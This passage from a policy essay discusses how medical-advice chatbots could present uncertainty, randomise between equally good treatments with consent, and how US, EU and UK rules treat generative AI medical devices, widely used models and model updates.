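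A model could give everyone the same clear instruction when a recommendation is strong. When a recommendation is conditional, as in the choice between lumpectomy and mastectomy, the model could explain the options the same way to everyone, mention any disagreement among experts, and ask each patient what matters to them.

Good evidence for this approach comes from decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and websites that explain medical options. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 trials. People who used the aids knew more about their options and were more likely to choose in line with their values than people who received usual care. Most of these aids contained fixed information that experts had checked, so a chatbot that explained the options less accurately might not work as well.

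The FDA's paper describes false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure, according to Innolitics. Too much emphasis on disagreement could also do harm. Someone having a stroke needs to be told to call an ambulance, and a parent who hears that "experts disagree" about measles vaccination may delay it for no good reason. Asking about preferences takes time, and some people would rather have a recommendation.

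The method depends on the committee grading the evidence correctly. If a committee is wrongly confident, the model will repeat that confidence to everyone.

### Choosing between equal options at random

When experts judge two treatments equally good and the patient has no preference, a model that always recommends the same one exposes everybody to any hidden fault in it. If the model instead chooses at random for each person, about half get each treatment and researchers can compare the results. This would also test some alternatives that a single adviser might otherwise neglect. The model should remember its choice so that a patient who asks again gets the same answer.

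Some hospitals already do something similar. A *learning health system* uses its routine care to find out what works. *Balanced Crystalloids versus Saline in Critically Ill Adults* (Semler et al., 2018) describes a trial in five intensive care units at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The units alternated each month between saline and balanced crystalloids, two types of intravenous fluid already in common use. Among 15,802 patients, 15.4% of those treated in the saline months died or had serious, lasting kidney problems, compared with 14.3% in the other months. The difference is about one patient in 90, which is too small for a doctor to notice. Later trials found no clear difference in deaths, so the advantage is uncertain, but a hospital that gave everyone saline could not have detected it.

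Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) give a different argument for randomizing in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They argue that everyone who could benefit from a scarce resource has some claim to it, and that a strict ranking gives no weight to the claims of those who narrowly miss out. The ranking may also depend on differences smaller than the model's error. A weighted lottery would give people with stronger claims a better chance without reducing everyone else's chance to zero.

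This argument applies to places in a specialist clinic, especially if several clinics use the same model and would all turn away the same patient. Most health advice isn't scarce, so the reasons to randomize it are that researchers can learn from the results and that a mistake would reach fewer people.

### The objection about consent

Assigning people to treatments at random is an experiment, and patients may object if nobody asked them. In a US trial called SUPPORT, for example, researchers randomly assigned 1,316 very premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within the range that hospitals normally used. In the lower group, 19.9% died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher group, but severe eye disease was more common among survivors in the higher group. In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the consent forms had not properly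 explained the risks to parents.

Defenders of the trial replied that babies outside it were receiving oxygen levels in the same range, depending on their hospital's habits. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since a model that always recommends the same one of two equal options doesn't give them a choice either. Many people find this kind of reply unconvincing. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) found that people often disapproved of randomized comparisons of two options even when they would have accepted giving either one to everyone.

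Faden, Beauchamp and Kass (2014), in *Informed Consent, Comparative Effectiveness, and Learning Health Care*, argue that some low-risk comparisons could go ahead with simplified consent or none, provided the health system has strong ethical oversight and is open with patients. An AI company would find it harder to meet these conditions, because it has a commercial interest in the results and may have no independent ethics committee.

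A chatbot could ask users for consent, however. In a British study called TIME, 21,104 people with high blood pressure joined online and agreed to be randomly assigned to take their tablets in the morning or the evening. The two groups had similar rates of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular disease. Asking for consent would reduce the number of participants, but a service with millions of users could still have enough. For now, it would be reasonable to randomize only low-risk choices, and only for people who have agreed.

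### US rules

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Innolitics quotes the agency's statement that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". General chatbots can therefore fall outside these rules even if millions of people ask them about symptoms. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

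A 2016 law also exempts some decision software for health professionals. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, among other things, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To qualify, software must also let professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Decision software for patients generally counts as a device, according to the training organisation CITI Program.

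The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026 with its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not seek public comment and that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

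The exemption relies on professionals to catch mistakes, but the doctors in the dermatology study often accepted a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it.

The August discussion paper rates risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. Neither measure includes the number of people who rely on the same model. A tool with 50 users would get the same rating as one with 50 million if both did the same job.

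The FDA has asked how device makers could detect updates to other companies' models, perhaps through contracts or technical checks, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers could also voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Quality rules already require device makers to recheck a product after changing its design, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*, but generative AI can drift without a distinct change.

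None of these proposals is policy yet. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for them, and Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors say developers should be responsible for safety because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

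Regulators have barely applied the device rules to generative AI so far. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. Innolitics mentions one product, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational system that follows a fixed medical protocol.

### EU and UK rules

How EU device law applies to software also depends on the maker's stated purpose, as official guidance from June 2025 confirms. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an outside body, and the rules get stricter as the possible harm to a patient increases. The number of patients does not affect the software's risk category.

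The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The number of registered users and the computing power used in training are among the criteria for deciding which models qualify. Since August 2025, these developers have had to assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. However, the official code of practice from July 2025 concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It mentions public health only as one of the broader areas in which developers should look for other risks.

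The EU's Digital Services Act also sets duties according to size. Search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Google, must assess risks to public health every year. They must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. AI summaries that answer medical questions could be such a feature.

In the UK, many makers of AI software place their own products in the lowest-risk category, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission said some of these products may need more oversight before use. It also recommended fines for companies that break the rules and a public source of safety information about each AI device. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's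 Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but has yet to implement them. Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the next phase of AI Airlock, the regulator's testing programme, will focus on monitoring devices already in use.

| Rules | Does the number of users affect how strict they are? | Who must hear about a model change? |
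|---|---|---|
| US device rules | No | The FDA, if the change is significant and the agency has not already approved a plan for it |
| EU device rules | No | The outside body that approved the device, if the change is substantial |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, as one criterion for extra duties | Companies that build on the model, through updated documentation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, from 45 million monthly users | No general duty to notify users, but the company must assess risks before critical changes |
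| UK device rules | No | The outside body that approved the device, if it needed one |

Device makers in all three places may have to warn users about a dangerous fault, but none of these rules requires the company behind a general chatbot to tell people that the chatbot's medical advice has changed or that an earlier answer was wrong.
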